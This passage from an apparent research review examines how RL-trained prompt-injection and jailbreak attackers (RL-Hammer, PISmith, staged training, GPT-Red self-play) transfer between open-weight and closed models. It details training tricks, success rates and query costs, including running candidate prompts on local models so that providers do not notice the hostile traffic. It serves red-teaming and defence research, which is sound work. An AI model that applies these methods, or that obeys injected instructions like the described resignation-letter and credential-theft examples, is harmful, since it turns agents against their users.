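Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) did test whether an attacker trained against open-weight models works against closed ones, using an earlier method called RL-Hammer. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, they trained a Llama-3.1 8B attacker on InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, one that its user needs and one that the attacker wants it to use. A program checks whether the agent used the attacker's tool with the right details.

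RL-Hammer trains the attacker on a resistant target and an easy one at the same time, and gives part of the reward for defeating either one. The easy target was always Llama 3.1 8B. Attackers trained only on a resistant target had nothing to learn from, and those trained only on an easy one learned strategies that failed against other targets. The table gives success rates on 100 test goals, with the attacker's training target in italics.

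| Attacker trained on | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained baseline) | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama and Meta-SecAlign-8B | 41% | 11% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama and GPT-4o | 94% | *98%* | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |

An attacker trained only on Llama almost always failed against closed models. Adding Meta-SecAlign-8B, the hardened version of the same Llama, as a training target raised the success rate from 2% to 41% on GPT-4o mini and from 0% to 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This supports the rule about harder training targets better than TRACE's evidence does, because the two targets are versions of one model. It isn't conclusive, since the second attacker also trained on two targets instead of one, and Wen and colleagues found that different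 training runs settled on different strategies.

Attackers that hadn't trained on GPT-5 succeeded against it at most 1% of the time. One trained on GPT-5-mini succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 0% against GPT-5, although OpenAI makes both.

RL-Hammer's attackers also tend to use the same wording for every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could reuse that wording without the attacker model. So these transfer rates are closer to a fixed prompt's than to those of an attacker that adapts to each goal.

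### Why nothing comes of constant failure

RL-Hammer and the staged attacker learn by comparing attempts. For each task, the attacker writes a group of $K$ prompts. Training then makes the prompts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because every prompt gets the same score.

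Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If a single prompt for task $z$ succeeds with probability $s(z)$, the expected share of informative groups is

$$\Lambda_K = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,1 - (1-s(z))^K - s(z)^K\,\big]$$

The first subtracted term is the probability that all $K$ attempts fail, and the second is the probability that all succeed. If $K = 8$ and every task is equally hard, about 0.8% of groups (one in 125) are informative at a success rate of 0.001, compared with about 57% at a success rate of 0.1.

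The average success rate isn't enough to work out this share. An attacker that always succeeds on one task in ten and never on the others also has an average rate of 0.1, but none of its groups are informative.

Transluce's propensity bound avoids the problem, but it mostly can't be used on closed models. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) uses a substitute that works on them, in which a second model compares each new injection with the best one so far. Two failed attempts can therefore still receive different scores.

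### PISmith and rare successes

The staged attacker learns with PISmith, a method designed for targets where attacks rarely succeed but sometimes do. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes to the usual learning rule. When successes are scarce, each one counts for more, and the attacker gets a bonus for keeping its prompts varied. Without the bonus, it tends to settle on whatever worked first and stop exploring.

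An attacker trained with both changes succeeded in 87% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The rate was 57% with only the variety bonus, 9% with only the extra weight, and 5% with neither.

The PISmith paper's transfer results cover new tasks against the same target. The attacker was trained on 100 examples from one question-answering collection, then tested on 13 collections, 12 of them new to it. With ten attempts per example, it succeeded on nearly all examples, compared with 70% for RL-Hammer.

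Agents with many tools were harder to attack. Against the closed model GPT-5-nano, a single PISmith attempt succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent but 24% on AgentDojo, where the agent has to choose among all its tools and fill in the details correctly. Adding training tasks from another benchmark raised the AgentDojo rate to 52%. A low success rate on new tasks can therefore result from narrow training as well as from a resistant target.

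Neither of PISmith's changes can help when no attacks succeed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.6. Yin and colleagues note in the PISmith paper that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against its own attacker, GPT-Red, which may partly explain the lack of successes.

### Staged training

The main tests in *Climbing the Hill* use AgentDyn, a benchmark built on AgentDojo. It has 560 cases involving shopping, daily life and code repositories. Some of the material the agent reads contains harmless instructions that it needs to follow, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds there. The attacker started as Qwen3-4B and was trained on the 180 repository cases.

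The two most important training targets are GPT-5.6-Luna and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra. An attacker trained directly on either model with PISmith had a 0% success rate against that model, even with ten attempts per case. RL-Hammer, which also trained on the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, had a 0% success rate against both.

After staged training that began with easier models, the final attacker reached an ASR@10 of 93.8% on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. Its single attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time on Luna and 18.3% on Terra. Its ASR@10 on Luna was 87.5% before it trained on Terra, so training on the harder model did not make it worse against the easier one.

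The choice of easy model mattered a great deal. Yin and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models as the first target. After training on Luna, the attacker that had practiced on one of them reached an ASR@10 of only 1.4%, while the attacker that had practiced on the other reached 87.5%. An easy first target is therefore not enough to make the attacker succeed. Longer training can't explain the difference, because both attackers went through the same number of stages.

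The more useful of the two models was newer and more resistant. It may have helped because its difficulty was closer to Luna's or because its training was more like Luna's, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. One clue is that the attacker trained on the less useful model wrote prompts that openly tried to override the user's request, a kind of conflict that resistant models learn to detect. The later attackers' prompts left the request in place.

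### How little success is enough

Training on an easier target helps if the attacker then sometimes succeeds against the next one. Yin and colleagues tested this on Terra by freezing two attackers that had not yet trained on it and giving each ten attempts at each of the 180 practice cases. The attacker that had not practised on Luna failed all 1,800 times, and after training on Terra its ASR@10 on the whole benchmark was 1.6%. The attacker that had practised on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts, and training on Terra then brought its ASR@10 to 45.0%.

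Those early successes came from only 11 of the 180 cases (6.1%), which averaged about three successes in ten attempts. With groups of eight, only about 6% of groups would have been informative, compared with about 14% if the same successes had been spread evenly over all the cases. Success on those 11 cases was apparently enough for the attacker to learn something that worked on hundreds.

Yin and colleagues say that the attacker without practice on Luna never got a signal to start from. That is probably a slight overstatement, because its final success rate was 1.6%, or nine cases. It must have had some successes during training, but they were too few or came too late to help much.

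The researchers reported no such measurement for Luna, so we can only infer from the final success rates that practice on one easy model transferred partially to Luna and practice on the other didn't.

### Practice on gpt-oss-20b against GPT-5.6

RL-Hammer can work on Luna, despite its 0% result. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an RL-Hammer attacker on Luna and reached 36%. It used InjecAgent, which is much simpler than AgentDyn, and its easy target was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b instead of Llama. Either difference could explain why this attacker found successes to learn from.

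They also trained three attackers only against versions of gpt-oss-20b, one undefended and two hardened against prompt injection. This directly tests whether attackers trained against an open-weight model work against GPT-5.6, and they mostly failed. The attacker trained against the undefended version succeeded on 1% of goals on Luna, and the two trained against hardened versions succeeded on 6% each. That is slightly better than the benchmark's fixed injections, which never worked on Luna.

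Transfer from a closed model to an open-weight one worked much better. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded on 76% of goals against Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model it had not encountered in training, compared with 16% for the fixed injections.

A result on the hardened models suggests that a harder training target helps only if the attacker sometimes succeeds. One of the two hardened models uses a new defence that learns to limit how much attention the model pays to untrusted text. Against this model, an attacker trained on it succeeded 3% of the time, while an attacker trained on the other, less resistant hardened model succeeded 10% of the time. Shilov and colleagues think the first attacker had too few rewards to learn from, since it succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the second. The gap of seven goals in 100 could be partly chance, but it is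 what we would expect from the formula for informative groups.

### Targets the staged attacker had not met

Yin and colleagues froze the final attacker and tested it on six models that weren't used in its training. The rates below allow ten attempts per case, except those in the second column. The fourth column leaves out the repository cases, which the attacker had trained on, so it shows the success rate when both the tasks and the target are new.

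| Unseen target | Single attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts, new tasks only | Untrained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 90.5% | 0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 30.5% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20.0% | 0% |

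These results are easier to interpret than SLINGSHOT's on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often complied with plain requests, because the baseline success rates were low. The untrained attacker succeeded in one of 560 cases on Muse Spark and in none on the other models. A standard fixed injection worked 3.6% of the time on the Qwen model and never on the other five. Nearly all of the attacker's success therefore came from its training.

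Much of the attacker's success on GPT-6-Luna, though, was on familiar tasks. With ten attempts, it succeeded on 80% of the repository cases, 47% of the daily-life cases and 15% of the shopping cases. Its overall success rate was 47.3%, slightly higher than the 45.0% on Terra, the last model it had trained on. On new tasks, however, it succeeded less often on GPT-6-Luna (31.8%) than on Terra (38.7%).

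The Qwen model was the second easiest target, even though it had extra training meant to help it resist attackers that adapt to a defence. There is no result for the model without that training, so the defence may still have helped somewhat.

Yin and colleagues also tested the attacker on a seventh unseen target, GPT-5.6-Sol, which they describe as the most resistant model in the GPT-5.6 family. Its ASR@10 was 7.3%, or 2.9% on new tasks. Although the attacker had trained on two other GPT-5.6 models, it did far worse on Sol than on any of the six unseen models from outside the family.

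The study has no results for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, including Claude Opus 5.5. The only evidence that the attacker transfers to the companies' strongest systems is therefore the weak result on Sol.

### Other conditions

The attacker also worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark it had not practised on. It reached an ASR@10 of 29.9% against Terra, where the untrained attacker never succeeded. The rate ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on team chat. Letting Terra reason for longer made it only slightly harder to attack. On AgentDyn, the attacker's ASR@10 fell from 48.4% at low reasoning effort to 43.6% at high effort.

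On these benchmarks, an attack succeeds when the agent does something its user didn't ask for, which isn't always dangerous. In the one AgentDyn case that Yin and colleagues print in full, the attacker's goal is to make the agent post a compliment on a code repository. An agent might do that and still refuse to move money. But the attacker's ASR@10 on Terra was 26.4% in AgentDojo's banking tasks, so the weakness isn't confined to harmless actions.

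### An attacker as a starting point

An attacker that succeeds only occasionally against a new model can still be useful, because it can learn from those successes. Yin and colleagues tested this by training the final attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, one of Meta's models. The attacker's ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%, and its single-attempt success rate rose from 14.2% to 61.9%. On tasks it had not been trained on, ASR@10 rose from 30.5% to 73.9%.

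They did not train a fresh attacker on Muse Spark for comparison. It would probably have made no progress, because the untrained attacker succeeded on none of the repository cases used for practice. The experienced attacker had already succeeded on 46.7% of them within ten attempts, so from the start it had plenty of groups of attempts it could learn from.

The attacker's gains from training on Muse Spark 1.2 carried over to version 1.3. Meta reports that 1.3 resists prompt injection better than 1.2, and the attacker trained on neither version had a lower ASR@10 against it, 22.0% compared with 35.5%. But the attacker trained on 1.2 reached 73.9% against 1.3 without further training, only about 8 points below its rate against 1.2. An update that makes a model more resistant in general may therefore offer much less protection from an attacker trained on the previous version.

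The same approach might work on Sol. On the repository cases, the final attacker's ASR@10 on Sol was 16.7%, well above the 6.1% that had been enough to start training on Terra. Yin and colleagues expect that further training would work, but they couldn't afford the queries to test this.

This kind of attack also has the weakness of needing many queries to the target. In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues count 15,000 for one training run on 100 examples. Wen and colleagues warn that a company could notice so many hostile prompts and ban the account. They suggest using models on the attacker's own computers to pick the most promising prompts before sending any to the closed model, but leave this to future work. Open-weight models would then have a supporting role even where an attacker trained only on them fails.

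## What transfer shows about weaknesses that models share

Some trained attackers succeed against models they were not trained on. This suggests that the new model shares a flaw with the one the attacker trained on, but that inference rests on several premises, and experiments rarely check all of them. If the models do share a flaw, a developer could look for weaknesses in its own model by studying an open-weight one, and a fix for one might protect the other.

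### From a successful attack to a shared flaw

Suppose an attacker trains on model A and then succeeds against model B. To infer a shared flaw, we have to assume that the successes on B are real, that they come from what the attacker learned on A, and that B fails for the same reason as A.

Judge errors can cause failed attacks to be counted as successes. The attacker also may not need what it learned from the open-weight model it trained against. In the SLINGSHOT tests, plain requests worked 41% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the success that Li and colleagues' investigator had on GPT-4o and Claude may have come from human jailbreaks in its earlier training data.

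It is hardest to check whether the two models fail for the same reason, because an attacker can use more than one trick. Suppose half of its prompts use role-play, which works only on model A, and half use official-sounding commands, which work only on model B. The attacker succeeds 50% of the time on each model, but no prompt works on both.

Researchers could rule this out by sending the same prompts to A and B. If half of the prompts work on each model, about 25% will work on both if the successes are unrelated, and 50% will if exactly the same prompts work on each. The comparison has to be between prompts for the same request, because an easy request tends to succeed on every model. None of the transfer studies of trained attackers described so far reports this overlap.

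Failed transfer is also weak evidence that B lacks A's flaw. A filter around B may have blocked the answer, or the attacker may have found only one of several ways to exploit the flaw.

Jailbreaks may transfer for three main reasons. Models may represent requests in similar ways internally, so a prompt that misleads one also misleads another. Developers may use similar safety data and methods, which leave similar gaps. A jailbreak may also transfer when the models share no specific weakness, either because the request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, or because the target refuses so weakly that most attacks work on it.

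### Similar representations

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence that internal similarity matters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that the models came from three families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers.

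To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same harmless prompts. For each prompt they recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at one layer in the middle or later part of the network. They then found the prompts whose activations were closest to it. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of prompt $i$ in model A, and there are $n$ prompts, the usual form of this measure is

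$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

A value of 0.28 means that, on average, 28% of a prompt's neighbours in one model are also its neighbours in the other. The measure works for models of different sizes and vocabularies because it compares only which prompts lie close together in each model.

Jailbreaks transferred more often between models that were more similar by this measure, and prompts that worked more reliably on the source model also transferred more often. Angell described the correlation with similarity as loose, but tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer. But the most similar pairs usually came from the same family, so they probably also shared much of their training data and safety training. We can't tell from the correlation alone which of these factors matters.

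The researchers therefore changed the similarity deliberately. They trained one model, the student, on answers to harmless instructions from another model, the teacher, whose weights stayed the same. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, because training only on harmless answers would have destroyed its safeguards. They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose most between a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and its Gemma 2 teacher, from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12.

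Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs. Angell called the increase on the fixed set of 10,329 prompts perhaps a little marginal, though it was greater for larger models. The researchers also used GCG, the suffix search, to make new attacks on each student before and after this training. For the larger models, suffixes made on the retrained student transferred at least about 50% more often than those made on the original student.

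In the experiment with fixed prompts, the transfer rate changed because retraining the student changed which prompts were counted. The rate covers only prompts that work well on the student. The teacher never changed, so each prompt was as likely to work on it after the experiment as before. Suppose ten prompts work on the student and two of them also work on the teacher, for a transfer rate of 20%. If the retrained student now refuses five of the eight that the teacher refuses, five prompts still count and two of them work on the teacher, so the rate rises to 40%.

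Something like this happened with one well-known role-play jailbreak, which worked very well on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, the Qwen model began to refuse it. This still shows that the two models' weaknesses became more alike, which would help an attacker choose which prompts to send to a closed model. The experiment with new suffixes is better evidence that similarity helps an attacker find attacks, although its results also include only suffixes that worked on the student.

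The researchers did not run a useful control, which would have been to train the student on the answers of an unrelated third model and then measure transfer to the original teacher. If transfer rose just as much, the cause would be the extra training and not the similarity. Someone at the talk asked whether the student's new resistance came from its teacher or was a side effect of any further training. Angell replied that he wasn't sure they had enough evidence to tell. He also said that they did not know the underlying mechanism and that it might differ between attacks. The paper makes a stronger claim, attributing jailbreaks to "a deeper flaw in the representations computed by models".

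Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that have the model play a character transfer much more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. They argue that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Some of the difference may arise because a model that can't decode a request can't give a harmful answer to it.

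Some attacks can transfer between models that don't have similar representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) and its later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. According to the later version, attacks on the input transfer readily, while attacks on the representations transfer only if the two models' internal geometries correlate. Text attacks target the input, so the transfer of a written prompt is not by itself evidence of similar geometry. The paper classes image attacks as attacks on representations because each model converts an image into activations in its own way.

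An earlier experiment fits that account. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) tested whether jailbreak images and text suffixes made on one model worked on another that also accepts images and text. The suffixes raised the attack success rate by 32.5 percentage points over the baseline, while the images raised it by 1.2. Two models can evidently share a weakness to text attacks but not to image attacks.

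Someone in the audience at Angell's talk raised a stronger objection to similarity as a full explanation. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but it would answer harmful requests before the training and refuse them afterward. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible. Burzyński and colleagues had more or less built one with their versions of Gemma. Attackers that had learned to defeat a less refusal-prone version still failed against the original.

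### Similar safety training

SLINGSHOT's attacker, trained against a Qwen model, also worked on DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, Gemini, but not on GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) attribute this pattern to each model's "safety genealogy", the data and methods its developer used to make it safe. Because success did not correlate with architecture or ability, they reason that it must have depended on safety training.

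However, they don't compare any safety data. Their evidence is the transfer results. When they first discuss DeepSeek, they say only that the result potentially indicates shared properties in the data, but in the discussion section they present this as a general conclusion about why models share vulnerabilities. This reasoning is close to circular, because they infer similar safety training from the transfer and then use it to explain the transfer.

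Their results on other Qwen models also count against the idea. The attacker did far worse on the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 than on DeepSeek, even though their safety training was presumably closer to that of the training target. Similar representations would also predict better transfer within the Qwen family, so neither explanation fits these results well.

Sharing a developer does not explain transfer either. Transluce's attacker, trained on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, reached 89% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but 2% on OpenAI's GPT-5-main. Similar safety training could still be the cause, because a company can train a small open-weight model and its main product quite differently. Only OpenAI knows how much safety data gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-main have in common.

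Adding circuit breakers to a Llama 2 model stopped AmpleGCG-Plus almost completely, so safety training clearly can affect whether an attack works. But this doesn't show that attacks transfer between companies' models because their safety training is similar.

Two models can also share weaknesses without having the same safety data. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, the student was trained only on its teacher's answers to harmless instructions, not on its refusals. If a developer trains a model partly on text from another company's model, the two could come to share weaknesses even though the companies wrote their safety data separately.

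This explanation should apply best to models that share both a parent and its safety training. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that had been fine-tuned (trained further for particular uses) from Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the parent's activations on a jailbreak prompt, whether the prompt would also work on a descendant. With activations from the parent's middle or later layers, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more on a descendant left out of its training. Weaknesses evidently pass from parent to descendant. But the descendants inherit the parent's representations along with its safety training, so the result fits both explanations equally well.

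### Nothing specific in common

Two models may both comply with an ambiguous request because they judged it the same way, without sharing any flaw. Nellessen and Kachman print the attacker's messages for two of SLINGSHOT's tasks. In one, the attacker tries to obtain a customer's identity number and password, which a careful agent should clearly refuse to provide. In the other, the attacker wants the agent to send somebody a direct message with set wording. That request is ambiguous, because an assistant might send such a message for its user every day.

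A target may also refuse so weakly that many different attacks work on it. Off-the-shelf attackers provide some evidence of this. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine widely used models through conversation. They conclude that the attackers' persuasive ability makes jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. The study used the attackers as released, so they couldn't have learned another target's quirks in training. Successes like theirs need only general persuasive skill and a target that gives way to it. Such skill isn't always enough, since TRACE's comparison methods, which used GPT-4o without further training, mostly failed against Llama and gpt-oss-20b.

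We can state what this explanation predicts with the rough formula used for training targets in the TRACE comparison, plus one more term:

$$J_{T'}(\theta_T) = a_T + b_{T'} + c_{T,T'}$$

As before, $a_T$ is the attacker's general strength and $b_{T'}$ is the target's general weakness. The new term, $c_{T,T'}$, is any extra success specific to that attacker and target. If models have nothing specific in common, $c$ is zero for every pair, and the difference in success between two targets should be the same whichever attacker we use.

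General attacker strength and general target weakness can't explain Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded on 36% of goals against Claude and 4% against Gemini. The attacker trained on Llama and GPT-4o succeeded on 0% against Claude and 56% against Gemini. If only general strength and weakness mattered, both attackers would have found the same target easier.

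The reversal shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had different weaknesses to prompt injection, but not that the training target determined which weakness each attacker found. RL-Hammer's training runs produce different strategies, so a second run on the same targets might have produced the opposite result.

Weak refusal explains much of SLINGSHOT's success on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less of its success on DeepSeek, which refused most plain requests. It is a very poor explanation for the success of Yin and colleagues' staged attacker on models that were new to it, because untrained attacks almost never worked on those models.

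### What happens inside a model when transfer fails

Failed transfers provide a different kind of evidence. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, studied which words in a prompt determine how a model interprets the user's intent. They added a short phrase for the model to complete with a description of the intent, then removed each word of the prompt in turn and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A word has high importance if removing it changes the prediction a lot.

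They illustrate the method with a five-word harmful request in which two words carry the harmful meaning. An early Llama 2 model without safety training gave all five words roughly equal importance. The table shows results for two safety-trained versions of Llama 2, without and with a 19-token GCG suffix that the researchers made using the smaller one.

| Share of importance | Llama 2 7B (source) | Llama 2 13B (unseen target) |
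|---|---|---|
| Plain request: the two harmful words | 58% | 58% |
| Plain request: the other three words | 42% | 42% |
| With suffix: the suffix | 63% | 35% |
| With suffix: the two harmful words | 15% | 26% |
| With suffix: the other three words | 22% | 39% |

The suffix accounted for most of the importance on the smaller model, which complied, but only about half as much on the larger one, which refused. Lin and colleagues conclude that the new target can refocus on the harmful words and so detect the intent that the original target missed. They found a similar change with PAIR, which surrounds the request with readable text. The added text's share of importance fell from 67% on the source model to 43% on the new target.

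The numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion. With the suffix attached, the larger model gives the request 65 points, and the two harmful words account for 26 of them, or 40%. Two of five words would get that share if all five mattered equally. So the larger model gave more importance to the request as a whole, but the harmful words did not stand out as they did without the suffix. Perhaps the model only needs to detect the request. The figures also cover only one request and two models from 2023, and deleting words to measure their importance is an indirect way to find out what a model recognises.

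Lin and colleagues blame overfitting: the search adapts the suffix too closely to one model's parameters. To test this, they swapped the two halves of the suffix and gave it back to the smaller model. The suffix's share of importance fell from 63% to 40%, although its tokens were the same. An attack that depends so much on the order of its parts is unlikely to work on a model with different parameters, even one from the same family with similar safety training.

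*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) generated 100 suffixes and found one that worked on a wide range of requests to a small Qwen model. The researchers had hoped to study more suffixes and models, but suffixes that worked across different requests and models were hard to find.

That paper is better known for showing that, in several open-weight models, refusal depends on one direction in the activations. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same idea to study transfer. Among the suffix properties it examined, transfer was most strongly linked to how far the suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. In some models, transfer was also linked to how strongly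 the request itself aligned with that direction.

Very different jailbreaks may act through a common mechanism inside one model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) derived a correction to the model's activations from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also made other classes less effective. Successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a prompt was harmful. But a common mechanism does not guarantee transfer, because two models can each have such a signal while different prompts suppress it.

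Trained attackers can also make a model refuse more often, which loss of effect alone doesn't explain. SLINGSHOT's attacker drew more refusals from GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku than plain requests did. Nellessen and Kachman found something similar with Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 19% of the untrained attacker's attempts and 30% of the trained one's. These models may refuse more because their developers had trained them against similar prompts.

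### Weaknesses of all models, of some and of the less robust

The claim that models share weaknesses can mean several things. The team Davies works with found a jailbreak for every system it tested, but that doesn't mean one attack worked on all of them. His term "universal jailbreak" can mislead here because it means a method that works for many harmful requests on a given model.

In these experiments, Yin and colleagues' staged attacker exploits the weakness that comes closest to being shared by all models. The attacker succeeded at least sometimes on all seven unseen models, which came from at least five developers. The weakness could be general because agents have to follow some of the instructions they find in their working material, and no developer has a perfect way to tell which ones. But the tests included no Claude model, and the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.6-Sol was only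 7%, so a somewhat better defence might remove the weakness.

A weakness could instead be shared by a cluster of models, some of them quite robust in other ways. Evidence for a cluster has to include reversals like the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where each model resists an attack that defeats the other. We would expect clusters if shared weaknesses came from similar representations, and also if they came from similar safety training. A developer that knew which open-weight models were in its own model's cluster could use attacks on them as an early warning.

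Most of the evidence also fits a simpler pattern, in which models can be ranked by robustness and an attack that defeats one model usually defeats the less robust ones. Transluce's two attackers, which used different rewards, produced the same ranking of seven closed models. Shilov and colleagues' attackers transferred well from GPT-5.6-Luna to an open-weight Llama but poorly from open-weight models to Luna. In the FAR.AI tests that The Cognitive Revolution covered, two of the closed models withstood hundreds of attacks that worked on the other two.

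If models form a single ladder from least to most robust, the lower ones share the lack of a defence that the higher ones have. That would explain why an attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b could defeat Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-5-main, without any special link between OpenAI's open-weight model and Google's closed one. The evidence isn't decisive, because both of Transluce's attackers trained on gpt-oss-20b. The order might reflect how closely each closed model resembles gpt-oss-20b, and an attacker trained on a Llama model might have produced a different ranking. TRACE compared attackers with different training targets, but tested them on too few of the same unseen models to settle the question.

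### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations are hard to separate because models from one family tend to share representations, safety training and a general level of robustness. An experiment would have to vary these separately. Researchers could take three open-weight base models from different developers, before any safety training, and give each one three different kinds of safety training, producing nine models. They would then adjust the training until all nine refused plain harmful requests about equally often, to remove the most obvious differences in robustness.

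Next, they would train an attacker on each model and test it on the other eight, using new tasks and an untrained baseline. Two of the eight share the training target's base model, two share its safety training, and four share neither. If similar representations cause transfer, the attacker should gain most on the two with the same base model, and the gain should increase with measured similarity. If similar safety training is the cause, it should gain most on the two with the same safety training. If nothing specific is shared, the targets should fall in the same order for every attacker, apart from chance.

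Safety training also changes a model's representations, so the researchers would need to measure similarity after that training rather than assume that models with the same base are alike. They would also need several attackers per model, since identical training runs can have very different results. At the $200 that Burzyński and colleagues spent per run, three attackers for each of the nine models would cost about $5,400, plus the cost of the safety training.

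Nobody outside the companies can do this with closed models, but a simpler test would answer part of the question. Researchers could train attackers on two unrelated open-weight models that are about equally hard to attack, then send both attackers' prompts to the same set of closed models. If both attackers' success rates put the closed models in the same order, that would favour the ladder. If one attacker did much better on Gemini and the other on Claude, and this held across repeated training runs, the closed models would have to share something specific with one training target or the other.

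## GPT-Red: an attacker OpenAI trained and kept

OpenAI has unlimited access to its own models, whereas outsiders have such access only to open-weight ones. In July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, an attacker that it trained using this access and does not plan to release. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. It trained directly on closed models, so it doesn't test transfer from open-weight ones. But it shows how well an attacker can generalise when its makers have plenty of computing power, and how much a developer can protect a model by training it on such an attacker's prompts.

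OpenAI had earlier complained, in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. By the end of 2025 it was using one to protect Atlas, its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the browser's agent. The attacker could test drafts on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. In OpenAI's published example, the user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on the attacks the attacker found and gave the new version to all Atlas users, but warned that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

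### Training the attacker and defenders together

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say that training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models, and they call it the largest published safety training run. By comparison, SLINGSHOT's attacker trained for 39 hours on four GPUs.

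The attacker trains by self-play, learning during the same run as the models it attacks. Each round gives a defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting private data. The attacker can change only something an outsider might plausibly control, such as the body of one email. It tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task with the attack in place.

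The rewards vary between tasks, but a simplified version shows how they work. Let $v$ be 1 if the attack is valid, $h$ be 1 if it achieves the attacker's goal, and $c$ be 1 if the defender completes its own task. Each is 0 otherwise. Then

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = v\,h, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-h)\,c$$

A defender that refuses to open any email blocks every attack sent by email, but it gets no reward because it hasn't completed its task. Without the factor $c$, refusing everything would be the easiest way to get a high reward.

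Self-play also helps the attacker succeed early in training. Simpler attackers learned nothing from GPT-5.6 because they lacked early successes. Yin and colleagues had to pick a series of models that were progressively harder to attack, but in self-play the defender becomes harder to attack as it learns. In a smaller experiment on the method, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

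The researchers also tried training only the attacker. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on one strategy. Most of the attackers trained on open-weight models were also trained this way, so the comparison would be very useful, but the paper gives no figures for it. In the self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender.

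Even self-play often produced a narrow range of attacks when there was only one defender, so Wallace and colleagues used many. In one experiment, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. This is close to the overlap test that the transfer studies lacked. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that one attacker can defeat several models by finding a different weakness in each.

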